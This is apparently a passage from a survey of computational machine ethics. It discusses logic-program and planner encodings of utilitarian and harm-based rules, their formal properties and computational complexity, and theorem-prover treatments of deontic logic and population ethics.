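In 2018, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia revised the program in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*. They no longer count an event as good merely because it leaves a right unviolated. Each right now protects a state, such as being alive, and an event is good if it restores that state and bad if it ends it. They didn't apply the new definition to the doctor's case, but the totals for the right to life would be –20, –25 and –30. Act utilitarianism would still permit only Alpha, because it picks the highest total and the order of the options would be the same. Benefits against costs, which permitted all three treatments in 2017, would now forbid them all, because it compares each total with zero.

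The revised program can also give credit for preventing harm. Berreby and colleagues tested this on a trolley case with five people on the main track, two on the side track and one on a bridge. Pushing the person off the bridge kills one and saves five, for a total of 4, while throwing the switch kills two and saves five, for a total of 3, so act utilitarianism permits only the push. If the program counted only what each action causes, the totals would be –1 and –2, and the benefits-against-costs principle would forbid both ways of saving the five.

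Good and bad effects can now have different weights, since many people think it worse to do harm than to fail to do good. This lets us test how firm the verdict on Gamma is. If a cure counts as 1 and a death as –*k*, Alpha scores 15 – 20*k* and Gamma scores 50 – 30*k*. Alpha scores higher only when *k* is above 3.5, so someone who thinks a death is two or three times as bad as a cure is good would still have to choose Gamma. The benefits against costs principle is more sensitive to *k*, and at *k* = 2 it forbids every treatment because all three totals are negative.

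Berreby and colleagues also rewrote the doctor's case so that the program derives the numbers of cures and deaths. They divided the 100 patients into 20 groups of five and gave each group one of six variants of the disease. Alpha cures the variant that 15 patients have and kills the 20 patients with another. Nobody can test for the variants beforehand, so the doctor must give everyone the same treatment. The helpfulness totals are still –5, 5 and 20, but the principle of least bad consequence now permits all three treatments. Each death event covers one group of five, so the worst single event is equally bad for every treatment. Even a treatment that killed the patients with one variant and cured nobody would pass. Berreby and colleagues noticed this and added a version of the principle that sums all the harm an action does, which again permits only Alpha.

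They corrected the error in the rule-utilitarian sum, and they state that their rule utilitarianism tests whether a rule passes or fails and does not search for the best rule. They also replaced the single rule about uncertain cures with two rules. Alpha, which nobody has tested on animals, falls under "do not support animal experiments". Beta and Gamma, which have been through clinical trials, fall under "do not use experimental treatments". The rule about animals now has a sum of –5, and the rule about experimental treatments has a sum of 5 + 20 = 25. As a result, the solver forbids Alpha, which it had permitted when all three treatments shared a rule, even though Alpha's effects on patients have not changed.

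In this encoding, an action is an instance of a rule if it complies with the rule, and breaking a rule does not affect the verdict. Giving Alpha breaks the rule against experimental treatments, and a rule utilitarian would normally object to Alpha because that rule has a good sum. The program forbids giving Alpha only because the action obeys the other rule, which has a bad sum.

Rule utilitarianism can forbid every option when it is encoded as a pass-or-fail test. In a further run, Berreby and colleagues added respect for the dead as a second value, which each transplant violates. Gamma's 30 transplants lower its total from 20 to –10. Act utilitarianism now permits Beta, the only treatment with a positive total. But Beta shares a rule with Gamma, and that rule's sum has fallen to 5 – 10 = –5, so rule utilitarianism forbids Beta and Gamma along with Alpha, leaving the doctor with no permitted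 treatment. Picking the highest total instead would always permit at least one action. Treating nobody would be an obvious answer here, but the program doesn't include that option.

The revised program needed 1.8 seconds for the doctor's case when the solver ran the models one after another, and 14 seconds when it ran them all at once. Deriving the trace of events took 1.6 of the 1.8 seconds, so the ethical rules took very little time. The program always has exactly one answer set, because every event has fixed effects. Berreby and colleagues point out that one could therefore translate it into Prolog with a few adjustments. They add that being able to produce several answer sets would become important once actions had uncertain effects or other agents could interfere.

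Later work addressed some of these limits. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) extends the approach from single actions to plans, allows several agents to act at the same time, and represents omissions precisely, which is needed to encode the doctor's missing option. The NESS program of Sarmiento and colleagues provides a stricter causal step. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) assigns each event a probability, whereas the doctor's program had only fixed numbers.

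Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, object that the 2017 framework assesses an action by one principle at a time and gives the agent no way to decide when the principles conflict. This happens in the doctor's case, where no treatment passes all five consequentialist rules when helpfulness is the good: Alpha fails benefits against costs, Beta fails act utilitarianism, and Gamma fails the principle of least bad consequence. Berreby and colleagues had aimed only to assess actions, and left open what an agent should do with the assessments. In 2018 they went a little further and ranked some principles by strictness. For example, any action that passes benefits against costs also passes the ban on purely harmful actions, so an agent can satisfy both by following the stricter one. This doesn't help the doctor choose between Alpha and Gamma, since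 act utilitarianism permits only Gamma and the principle of least bad consequence permits only Alpha.

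## Choosing the rule that selects permissible plans, and what it costs to compute

The doctor's program reports what each ethical rule permits, but a programmer who wants a single verdict has to pick a rule. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024) define five consequentialist rules in the situation calculus and prove which of fifteen general properties each one has, such as always permitting at least one plan. They suggest that a programmer decide which properties a task requires, then look for a rule that has them.

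### Five rules for selecting plans

Each rule is a selection function that takes the set of available plans, Π, and the starting situation, and returns the permissible plans. Π contains only plans that the agent can carry out and that reach a goal the programmer already accepts. The function may return all of them or none.

Two of the rules use a function *g* that scores how good a plan's final state is. The other three use a list of statements that describe harms. The list doesn't record how severe each harm is, so these rules treat a scratch and a death alike.

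Suppose a pipe has burst in a block of flats and flooded the cellar. The caretaker can wait for the plumber, close the main valve, or close the valve and drain the cellar with a pump. Closing the valve leaves the residents without water. A flooded cellar has a value of –3, and leaving the residents without water has a value of –2.

| | Cellar flooded | Taps dry | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | No | –3 |
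| Wait | Yes | No | –3 |
| Drain | No | Yes | –2 |
| Close valve only | Yes | Yes | –5 |

Utilitarianism permits the plans with the highest value of *g*:

{π ∈ Π : *g*(π) ≥ *g*(π′) for every π′ ∈ Π}

Here it permits only draining. The next rule permits every plan that ends in a better state than the one it started from:

{π ∈ Π : *g*(π) > *g*(∅)}

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty plan, which leaves the starting state unchanged. Limarga and colleagues call this rule hedonism, although it does not concern pleasure. It resembles Berreby and colleagues' test of benefits against costs, except that a plan that makes things neither better nor worse fails it. Hedonism also permits only draining, since –2 is better than –3.

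Comparing plans with the starting state causes problems when things are about to get worse. If the cellar were still dry when the pipe burst, the start would count as 0 and every plan would end below 0. Hedonism would then forbid even draining, which prevents the flood. The same problem occurs in Limarga and colleagues' example of a burning building. Nobody is hurt at the start, so no plan can make the employees safer than they were.

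The remaining rules concern harm. Let *H*(π) be the set of harmful statements that are true after plan π, *H*₀ the set of those true at the start, and *U* the set of those true after every available plan, which are the unavoidable ones. In a slightly condensed notation, the rules are:

- No new harm: *H*(π) \ *H*₀ ⊆ *U*. Any harm that the plan adds is unavoidable.
- Remove harm: *H*(π) ∩ *H*₀ ⊆ *U*. Any harm that was there at the start and remains is unavoidable.
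- Harm avoidance: *H*(π) ⊆ *U*. Any harm at the end is unavoidable, whether old or new.

The "no new harm" rule permits only waiting, and the "remove harm" rule permits only draining. The "harm avoidance" rule permits exactly the plans that pass both, so here it permits no plan. Each plan leaves a harm that some other plan avoids, and the rule does not check whether any single plan avoids all the harms.

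All five rules evaluate only the end state. If the residents go without water for a week and then get it back, the week without water adds nothing to *g*. To make that week count, the programmer has to add a fluent such as "the residents have gone without water", which stays true once it becomes true.

### Fifteen properties

Limarga and colleagues take eight properties from the literature on ethics and adapt the other seven from social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of choosing among options. A well-known result in that field is the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting system can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

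| Property | What it requires | Rules that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | A plan that ends in the same state as a permissible plan is permissible | All five |
| Maximal welfare | No available plan is better than a permissible one | Utilitarianism |
| Aggregationism | A plan at least as good as a permissible one is permissible | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
| Independence | A permissible plan stays permissible whatever the alternatives are | Hedonism |
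| Beneficence | Every permissible plan improves on the start | Hedonism |
| Positive responsibility | A plan that makes the same new facts true as a permissible plan is permissible | No new harm |
| Negative responsibility | A plan that keeps the same old facts true as a permissible plan is permissible | Remove harm |
| Harmlessness | A plan with no harms beyond those of a permissible plan is permissible | The three harm rules |
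| Consistency preservation | If there are any plans, at least one is permissible | Utilitarianism |
| Iteration | Applying the rule again to the permissible plans removes none of them | All five |
| Cut | Permissible plans stay permissible when impermissible ones drop out | All five |
| Aizerman | Impermissible plans stay impermissible when other impermissible ones drop out | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
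| Chernoff | Permissible plans stay permissible when any other plans drop out | All five |
| Sen | If two sets share a permissible plan, every plan permissible among their common members is permissible in both sets | All five |
| Arrow | If a smaller set keeps at least one permissible plan, its permissible plans are exactly those it has kept | All five |

Utilitarianism has ten of the fifteen properties. Hedonism also has ten, according to the paper's summary table. The theorem lists only four for hedonism, but the other six follow from the definition, since hedonism applies the same fixed test to every plan. "No new harm" and "remove harm" have eight each, and "harm avoidance" has seven.

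These totals don't measure how good a rule is. A rule that forbids every plan in every situation would have fourteen of the fifteen properties, because most of them impose requirements only when some plan is permissible. The exception is consistency preservation, which only utilitarianism guarantees among the five rules. Limarga and colleagues doubt that ethics needs this guarantee, since every option in a dilemma may be wrong. A machine that must act will still need a default for when its rule permits no plan.

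The guarantee also assumes that there is a best plan. Suppose the caretaker can plant trees, each tree adds 1 to *g*, and plans have no maximum length. Then adding another tree improves any plan, so utilitarianism permits none of them. Limiting the length of plans solves the problem.

Limarga and colleagues say they have not proved that any group of properties picks out a single rule, but three properties are enough to pick out utilitarianism. Maximal welfare allows only the best plans to be permissible. Consistency preservation requires at least one plan to be permissible, so that plan must be one of the best. Aggregationism makes every plan as good as that one permissible too. A rule with these three properties therefore permits exactly the best plans, as utilitarianism does.

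The Aizerman property shows how the harm rules depend on the available options. In the flooded building, harm avoidance permits nothing. If the pump breaks, draining is no longer an option and the flood becomes unavoidable, so waiting, which was impermissible, becomes permissible. It follows from the definitions that removing impermissible plans can change the verdict on the others only if the rule permitted nothing to begin with.

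### The same outcome and the same concern for everyone

Following John Stuart Mill, Limarga and colleagues describe utilitarianism in terms of consequential equivalence, maximal welfare, aggregationism and impartiality. They give no formula for impartiality because they hold that consequential equivalence implies it. They reason that a verdict based on the outcome can't also be based on who is affected.

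The outcome of a plan includes who is affected, so a program can satisfy consequential equivalence and still favor one person. Suppose that Anna is one of six residents and that the programmer has written a *g* that counts her welfare ten times. One plan gives Anna 1 unit of welfare, and another gives 1 unit to each of the other five. The totals are 10 and 5, so the program permits only the plan that helps Anna. With equal weights, the totals would be 1 and 5, and the program would permit only the other plan. The weighted program still gives the same verdict on any plans with the same end state, so consequential equivalence holds. The other nine properties also hold, because they follow from the rule whatever *g* is.

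To rule this out, we must require *g* itself to stay the same when two people swap their levels of welfare. The biased *g* fails this condition because moving one unit from Anna to a neighbour lowers the total from 10 to 1. Voting theory has a similar condition, anonymity, under which swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result.

*g* can satisfy anonymity without being utilitarian. A function that returns the welfare of the worst-off resident also doesn't depend on names, and a program that maximised it would have all ten properties. A utilitarian would still reject that program because it doesn't add up the residents' welfare. The properties therefore test only how a program chooses once it has the values of *g*.

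### What a verdict needs to know

Utilitarianism has the Chernoff property, meaning that the best plan stays permissible when other plans are removed. It lacks independence, because adding a better plan makes the previous best one impermissible. Limarga and colleagues compare this with wealth, since the richest person in Timbuktu need not be the richest person in the world.

Whether a rule judges a plan independently of its alternatives affects how much a program has to compute. To apply hedonism, the program simulates a single plan and compares its end state with the start. Utilitarianism requires it to consider every alternative as well, since any one of them could change whether the plan is permissible.

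Finding the best plan is easy if somebody has listed the alternatives. A program with a list of 100 plans can simulate each one and keep the best, as the doctor's program does with three treatments. But the list can get very long. If a plan may use each of three actions at most once, in any order, there are 15 plans with at least one action. With ten actions, there are 9,864,100. If actions can be repeated, the number of plans has no limit unless the programmer sets one.

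A planner usually works without such a list. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel start from a description of the facts, the actions and the events that happen on their own, and a utility for each fact and action. A state's utility is the sum of the utilities of the facts true in it. A plan is permissible for the utilitarian if no state the agent could have reached has a higher utility than the plan's end state.

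Lindner and colleagues judge the plan as a whole because judging its actions one at a time would make an action that lowers utility now impermissible, even if it were the only way to a much larger gain later. In an earlier version of the paper, they call their reading act-utilitarian because it ignores what the agent causes or intends.

### Why checking a utilitarian plan is hard

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. Action-based duties are easy to check by this measure. In Lindner and colleagues' version, a plan is permissible if none of its actions has a negative utility. The program looks up one number per action, so the check runs in linear time, meaning that a plan twice as long takes twice as long to check.

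Checking whether a plan is permissible for a utilitarian is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description, such as its square or cube. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case, which means that each addition to the description can multiply the running time. Most researchers think that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

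The computation can take this long because a short description can stand for a huge number of states. Thirty facts that are each true or false allow more than a billion combinations, and reaching the best one may require passing through most of the others. The program can still use little memory because it doesn't have to store all these states. To show that a plan is impermissible, it can guess a better state and then guess a sequence of actions that leads there, one action at a time, keeping track of only the current state. A standard theorem shows that a systematic search can replace the guessing without using much more memory.

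Lindner and colleagues prove that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE by showing how to use a utilitarian verdict to tell whether any given planning problem has a solution. For example, we might want to know whether a warehouse robot can move a blocked crate to the exit. Deciding whether planning problems of this general kind have a solution is already PSPACE-complete. We then add two lamps to the warehouse, each worth 1 when lit, and make everything else worth 0. The robot can light the green lamp at any time, but it can light the red lamp only when the crate is at the exit.

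The robot's plan to light the green lamp and stop has one step and a utility of 1, so it is easy to carry out and evaluate. All the difficulty is in checking the alternatives. The plan is impermissible exactly when the robot could have lit both lamps, which was possible only if there was a way to get the crate out. A fast method for checking whether a plan is permissible under the utilitarian rule would therefore also be a fast method for solving every planning problem.

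### The other principles

Lindner and colleagues also classify four principles about harm.

| Principle | What the program has to rule out | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based duties | A bad action in the plan | Linear time |
| Do no harm | A harm that would be absent if the agent had left out some of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | A harm that serves as a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
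| Double effect | A bad action, a bad goal, a goal with nothing good in it, harm as a means, or an end state whose utility isn't positive | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | A harm that any other plan would have avoided | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | A reachable state with higher utility | PSPACE-complete |

In a co-NP problem, one counterexample is enough to prove the answer is no, and a computer can check it quickly. For the do-no-harm principle, the counterexample is a selection of actions the agent could have left out to avoid the harm. To prove that the plan is permissible, the program may have to rule out every selection, and a plan of 20 actions has 1,048,576 of them. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP, which lies within PSPACE and which most researchers believe is smaller than PSPACE.

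The program has to consider whole selections of actions because leaving out one action may not prevent a harm. If two actions in a plan would each cause the same harm, the agent has to leave out both to prevent it. By considering whole selections, Lindner and colleagues avoid the but-for test's problem with two sufficient causes, as long as both are actions in the same plan.

The proof that do-no-harm is as hard as any problem in its class turns a standard logic puzzle into a plan, so that finding the right actions to leave out amounts to solving the puzzle. One action in the printed proof leaves the harm in place when it should remove it, but this looks like a misprint, and the argument works once it is corrected. Double effect falls into the same class because four of its five conditions are quick to check and the other is the ban on instrumental harm.

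The Asimovian principle is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. It is almost the same as Limarga and colleagues' harm avoidance and has the same weakness, which appeared in the flooded cellar. It permits no plan in either the switch case or the footbridge case, because somebody dies whatever the agent does and each death was avoidable.

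The rules in the table take a lot of computation to check when their verdicts depend on a very large number of other things the agent could have done or left undone, whether the rules concern duties or consequences. The last condition of double effect concerns consequences, since it requires the plan's end state to have positive utility, but the program can check it quickly by simulating the plan and adding up the result. Do-no-harm is a duty that is hard to check, even though it also applies to a single plan and its parts.

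### Results that seem to disagree

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, had earlier reached a different ranking. He stated a condition that an agent must satisfy under each of hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, which judges actions by duties, and analysed how long each condition takes to satisfy. He found hedonism the least complex and the other two equally complex. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that on this analysis consequentialism and deontology both require exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the result that judging by duties takes linear time and utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete.

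For utilitarianism there is no real conflict. Any problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time, so both results can be true.

The disagreement about duties comes from treating "deontology" as one problem. For every action, Lindner and colleagues' program receives a number that settles whether the action is wrong, so it only has to look the number up. If the program had to work out whether an action violates a duty, it could need much more computation. Kant's test, for example, depends on what would happen if everyone acted on the same principle, so a program that applied it would have to predict the behaviour of a whole society. A complexity result applies to one precisely stated problem, and the same moral theory can produce an easy problem or a hard one, depending on what the programmer supplies.

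In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) separate the computation needed to simulate one course of action from that needed to compare several, which earlier comparisons did not distinguish. The computation for one simulation grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the number of people and relationships the program represents. Comparing courses of action may require an exponential number of these simulations. They add that the comparison can stay manageable when people mainly affect those close to them, because the program can then handle parts of the problem separately.

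### Settling for a good plan

A utilitarian can reply that nobody has to search for the best plan, because calculation takes time and delay has consequences. Suppose an ambulance service could send the nearest vehicle at once, with a result worth 8, or spend twenty minutes finding an allocation that would have been worth 10. If the patients lose 5 while they wait, the careful calculation yields only 5. A utilitarian should then prefer the quick rule because it produces the better result. This applies to a machine the distinction that Hare and Railton defended between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure.

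The reply seems to lead to a regress, because calculating how long to calculate also takes time. In practice, the programmer can stop the regress by testing several procedures beforehand and installing the one that does best on average, with delays counted.

In a small experiment of this kind, Stenseke and Balkenius simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions whose values were whole numbers between –40 and 40. Each program made 300 decisions and could obtain an action's value only by trying it. The first program tried every action in a situation, then compared all the recorded values whenever that situation recurred. The second chose the first action it found with a positive value, which was much faster but gave only satisfactory results. The third searched like the first, then saved its best action as a rule for that situation. It did as well as the first program and used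 one twentieth of the resources.

The saving is real, but the set-up favoured it. Each situation came up about thirty times on average and never changed, so a stored answer stayed correct. The exhaustive program also repeated comparisons it had already made. In a changing world, the lack of independence would become a problem again. A stored rule such as "if the cellar floods, wait for the plumber" is correct only for the options that existed when the program worked it out, and it goes out of date when somebody buys a pump. The experiment also didn't count the bad actions that the programs performed in order to discover that they were bad. Stenseke and Balkenius accept this method only where no action can have devastating results.

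Kanwal and colleagues give an example of how a shortcut can lead to a worse result. They model five people on a social network: two extremists, two moderates, and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but leave resentment that fades slowly. The results below are negative because they measure polarisation and disagreement.

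| Steps considered | Extremists only | Connector as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | –0.297 | –0.088 |
| 10 | –0.581 | –0.715 |
| No limit | –0.634 | –0.955 |

A program that looks two steps ahead also permits the connector, and ends up about 0.32 worse off than it could have been. Kanwal and colleagues call this loss regret, and propose to compare moral strategies by how much regret each one produces with the same amount of computation. On this view, following rules is one way to reduce calculation. A deontologist would object that this comparison measures every strategy by total welfare, and so treats duties as shortcuts to a utilitarian goal. Another difficulty is practical, since the program would need the figures in the bottom row to know its regret, but it looked only two steps ahead because calculating them would have taken too much computation.

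In general, no quick method can guarantee a fixed share of the best possible result, such as half. If the red lamp in the warehouse example is worth 1,000 instead of 1, the best possible utility is 1,001 when the robot can get the crate out and 1 when it can't. A method that always achieved at least half of the best would light the red lamp whenever that was possible, so it would still solve every planning problem. Guaranteeing a tenth or a hundredth is no easier, because the same argument works with a more valuable red lamp. Such guarantees are possible only for problems with some special structure that the program can exploit.

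A program that stops its search early can still prove that a plan is impermissible if it has found a better one. Proving that a plan is permissible is harder, because a better one might be among the plans the program hasn't checked. The program can still prove it without checking them all if the plan reaches a known limit that no plan can exceed. If 100 people are in danger and a plan saves all of them, no other plan can save more. If the plan saves 92, the program can report that it falls short of the best plan by at most eight, but can't yet classify it as permissible.

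## Proving results about utilitarian obligation with theorem provers

A planner finds the best plan for one case, while a theorem prover can prove a result for every case that fits a set of axioms. For example, if two actions have the same total utility, an act utilitarian must either permit both or forbid both. A programmer could check this claim by running an encoding on a hundred examples, but a proof from the definition of act utilitarianism would also cover all the others.

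Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, argue that proof matters for trust because software that has passed every trial may still fail the next one. They propose that robots perform only actions that a prover can show to be permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people, and that they perform every action that is obligatory in that logic, except in cases of ties or conflicts. This guarantee depends on the axioms. If they omit a patient's allergy, a prover can correctly prove that giving the patient a harmful drug is permissible.

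A prover can also show that axioms contradict one another. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot with inconsistent axioms could prove that any action is both permissible and forbidden. Provers have exposed flaws in rivals to utilitarianism. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) found that Kant's universal-law test is inconsistent as an axiom unless it excludes badly formed principles of action. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) found and fixed minor flaws in Alan Gewirth's argument for universal rights.

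### Obligation by dominance

The philosopher John Horty set out a utilitarian deontic logic in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*. In his models, the present has several possible futures, each with a value. An agent chooses a set of these futures, and chance and the choices of other agents determine which one in the set comes about. The agent sees to it that something is true if it is true in every future in the chosen set.

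Suppose an agent has 5 units of money and can either keep it, which leads to a future worth 5, or gamble it, which leads to a future worth either 10 or 0. Under one simple rule, whatever happens in the best possible future ought to happen. The agent gambles in the future worth 10, so under this rule it ought to gamble. Horty rejects the rule because the agent can only choose to gamble, not to win, and may end up with nothing.

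His alternative compares whole choices. Let *K* and *K*′ be two choices, and let *S* be the set of futures that remain possible once all the other agents have chosen.

- *K*′ is at least as good as *K* if, for every such *S*, each future in both *K*′ and *S* is worth at least as much as each future in both *K* and *S*.
- *K*′ dominates *K* if *K*′ is at least as good as *K*, but *K* is not at least as good as *K*′.
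- With finitely many choices, the agent ought to see to something exactly when every undominated choice guarantees it.

In the gambling case there are no other agents, so we compare all the futures directly. Neither choice dominates the other, because gambling can yield either less (0) or more (10) than the 5 from keeping the money. The agent therefore has no obligation to gamble and none to refrain.

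The chance of winning makes no difference to this result. If it is *p*, gambling has an expected value of 10*p*, which exceeds the 5 from refraining when *p* is above 0.5. But in Horty's logic, an agent with a 99 per cent chance of winning has no obligation to gamble, and one with a 1 per cent chance has no obligation to refrain, because the models record which futures are possible but not how likely they are. For a single agent, one choice dominates another exactly when it has the higher expected value under every assignment of positive probabilities to the futures. Obligations based on dominance therefore don't depend on estimates of probability, but there are few of them. If a treatment is worth 100 when it works and –1 when it causes a rash, and doing nothing is worth 0, then a one-in-a-million chance of the rash is enough to remove the obligation to treat.

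Dominance also departs from act utilitarianism when several agents are involved. In the earlier example of the polluted lake, running the medicine factory is better than shutting it if the speaker factory runs, but worse if the speaker factory stays shut. Neither choice dominates, so the medicine factory has no obligation under Horty's definition, even if the speaker factory is running. An act utilitarian who knew this would say that the medicine factory ought to run.

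### From Horty's logic to Athena

Researchers needed axioms and rules of inference to use Horty's logic in a prover, and the logician Yuko Murakami provided them. The language has the usual connectives and expressions for "it is settled that", "the agent sees to it that" and "the agent ought to see to it that", but no expression for the value of a future.

Axioms in this language can therefore state only what is true of obligation whatever the values are. For example, an agent can do whatever it ought to do. Among finitely many choices, at least one is undominated, so if every undominated choice guarantees a result, the agent can guarantee it. But the axioms do not determine whether an agent ought to gamble, because "winning is worth 10" is not a sentence of the language. A programmer who wants a verdict on a particular case has to add premises about what the agents ought to do or what a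 code requires of them.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello encoded Murakami's system in Athena, a proof system Arkoudas developed. They encoded the rules of proof instead of the models with their futures and values. They wanted people to be able to follow the proofs, so they recommend natural deduction, in which one makes an assumption, derives something from it and then discharges the assumption, much as mathematicians do. They consider resolution, the method in MedEthEx, impenetrable to almost everyone. If the automated reasoning can't settle a question, they think the robot should stop and ask a person, who can use the same system to investigate.

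In their example, one hospital robot looks after a patient on life support whose organs could save five other people, and a second looks after a patient who needs very expensive painkillers. Dyoub and colleagues report that the candidate ethical codes ranged from a harsh utilitarian one, under which the first robot ends life support and the second delays the painkillers, to a benevolent one, under which they do neither. The programmers wrote the codes as formulas, added the moral outcomes of the robots' actions, and queried Athena about each code to decide which should govern the robots.

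Athena could show what followed from each code, but it did not derive the harsh code from the patients' welfare. The programmers had already worked out what they thought a harsh utilitarian would require. In the doctor's program, by contrast, the solver derived the verdict from the outcomes.

### Duty and utility in a knowledge base

Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, encoded the models instead of the rules of proof, so their program does contain values. They used IDP, a knowledge-base system in which a programmer writes general definitions and describes a case, and a solver fills in whatever the definitions imply. The definition of obligation, slightly tidied, is:

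```
eval(w,estit(a,P)) <- !w1: (Optimal_Choice(a,m,w1) => eval(w1,P)).
```

The symbol `!` means "for all". The formula "agent *a* ought to see to *P*" is true if *P* is true in every possible world that belongs to one of the agent's undominated choices at moment *m*. A possible world here is the present moment together with one of its futures.

They applied this to the two hospital robots. Each combination of actions has a utility and a rank according to duty. The utility is the average of the two robots' contributions. Ending life support contributes 1, and delaying the painkillers contributes 2.

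| | First robot continues life support | First robot ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Second robot gives painkillers | Duty: best. Utility: 0 | Duty: middle. Utility: 0.5 |
| Second robot delays them | Duty: middle. Utility: 1 | Duty: worst. Utility: 1.5 |

The two orders are almost opposites. Baniasadi and colleagues define one world as ethically at least as good as another if it is at least as good by either order, but this would make all four worlds equally good. In the example they use a lexicographic ranking instead, with duty first and utility only to break ties. From best to worst, the results are then that both robots do their duty, only the second violates it, only the first violates it, and both violate it.

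They conclude that the first robot ought to continue life support and the second ought to give the painkillers. The first conclusion follows from their definition of dominance, but the second does not. The definition requires every world in one choice to be at least as good as every world in the other, without holding the other robot's choice fixed. Giving the painkillers while the first robot ends life support is worse than delaying them while the first robot continues it. Neither of the second robot's choices dominates the other, so the second robot has no obligation.

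Horty's definition gives the intended result. Giving the painkillers dominates for the second robot because it is the better choice whether or not the first robot ends life support. The choice of definition could also affect the first robot. If the organs contributed 3 instead of 1, the tie in the middle of the duty ranking would go the other way. The first robot would then lose its obligation to continue life support under the printed definition but keep it under Horty's, because continuing would still be better whatever the second robot did.

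They also encoded a case with a single robot that looks after an elderly woman. A fire alarm sounds just as her medicine is due, though there is no sign of fire. The possible utilities are 2 or 1 for giving the medicine, 3 or 2 for calling the fire brigade, and 0 for anything else. If outcomes are ranked by duty first, giving the medicine dominates. If they are ranked by utility alone, calling the fire brigade dominates, since even its worse result is as good as the better result of giving the medicine. If they are ranked by utility first, with duty breaking ties, giving the medicine ranks higher when both actions yield 2, so neither dominates the other and the robot is no longer obliged to call the fire brigade.

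For each case, the solver worked on a small, finite set of worlds. It could determine which obligations hold in those worlds, but this does not prove that they hold for all hospitals or all robots. An advantage of the restriction is that questions about a finite case are decidable, meaning a computer can always answer them eventually. No general method can answer every question about what follows from a set of first-order axioms.

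### Conditional obligation in Isabelle

Xavier Parent, who worked on the IDP program, later worked on a different utilitarian problem using a more powerful tool, Isabelle/HOL, which is a proof assistant for higher-order logic. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) used it to encode a logic of conditional obligation. Higher-order logic allows general statements about sets and functions as well as individual things, so a programmer can define the models of another logic inside it and then prove theorems about all of them.

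In this encoding, a sentence is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A relation written `r` ranks the worlds, and `v r x` means that world *v* is at least as good as world *x*. The main definitions are:

```
opt<φ>  ≡ λv. φ(v) ∧ (∀x. φ(x) ⟶ v r x)
O<ψ|φ>  ≡ λw. opt<φ> ⊆ ψ
```

The first line defines the optimal φ-worlds as those at least as good as every other φ-world. The second makes ψ obligatory, given φ, if all the optimal φ-worlds are ψ-worlds. For example, if the caretaker drains the cellar in all the best worlds where it is flooded, then the caretaker ought to drain it, given that it is flooded. An earlier proof showed that this translation is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

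Isabelle has two tools that make such an encoding easy to experiment with. Sledgehammer passes a conjecture to several automatic provers and reports whether any of them proves it. Nitpick searches for a counter-model, a small set of worlds in which the conjecture fails, and can also look for a model in which a set of premises is true. Isabelle verified the general theory, with 82 such problems, in under two minutes on an ordinary computer. Parent and Benzmüller found Nitpick's answers easier to interpret than Sledgehammer's, because Nitpick displays the whole model, while Sledgehammer lists the facts a proof uses but not its steps. Sledgehammer's output therefore falls short of the readable proofs that Bringsjord and colleagues wanted robots to supply.

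### Three premises about populations

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that a utilitarian who adds up welfare must accept what he called the repugnant conclusion, which is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. This follows because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed total.

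Parent and Benzmüller encoded a smaller puzzle, the mere addition paradox, which compares three populations. Repeating its reasoning leads to the repugnant conclusion.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 people at 10 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

The paradox has three premises, each of which many people find plausible:

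- P0: A is better than B. Someone who denied this would have to accept each further step towards a huge population with very poor lives.
- P1: A+ is at least as good as A, because adding people whose lives are worth living can't make things worse.
- P2: B is better than A+, because it has more welfare, both in total and on average, and shares it equally.

If "at least as good as" is transitive, P1 and P2 imply that B is at least as good as A, which contradicts P0.

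Any program that gives each population a single outcome value must violate one of the premises, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Comparing totals violates P0 and leads toward the repugnant conclusion. If the program compares averages instead, it violates P1, which means that adding people with good lives can make the world worse. Baniasadi and colleagues used averages in the hospital example, but totals would have given the same result because every world contained two robots. The choice matters when the options contain different numbers of people.

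The philosopher Larry Temkin and others have proposed keeping the premises and giving up transitivity. To test this, Parent and Benzmüller expressed the premises as statements about obligation. They translated "A+ is at least as good as A" as "A+ is permissible, given that A or A+ is the case", and "A is better than B" as "A is permissible and B is forbidden, given that A or B is the case".

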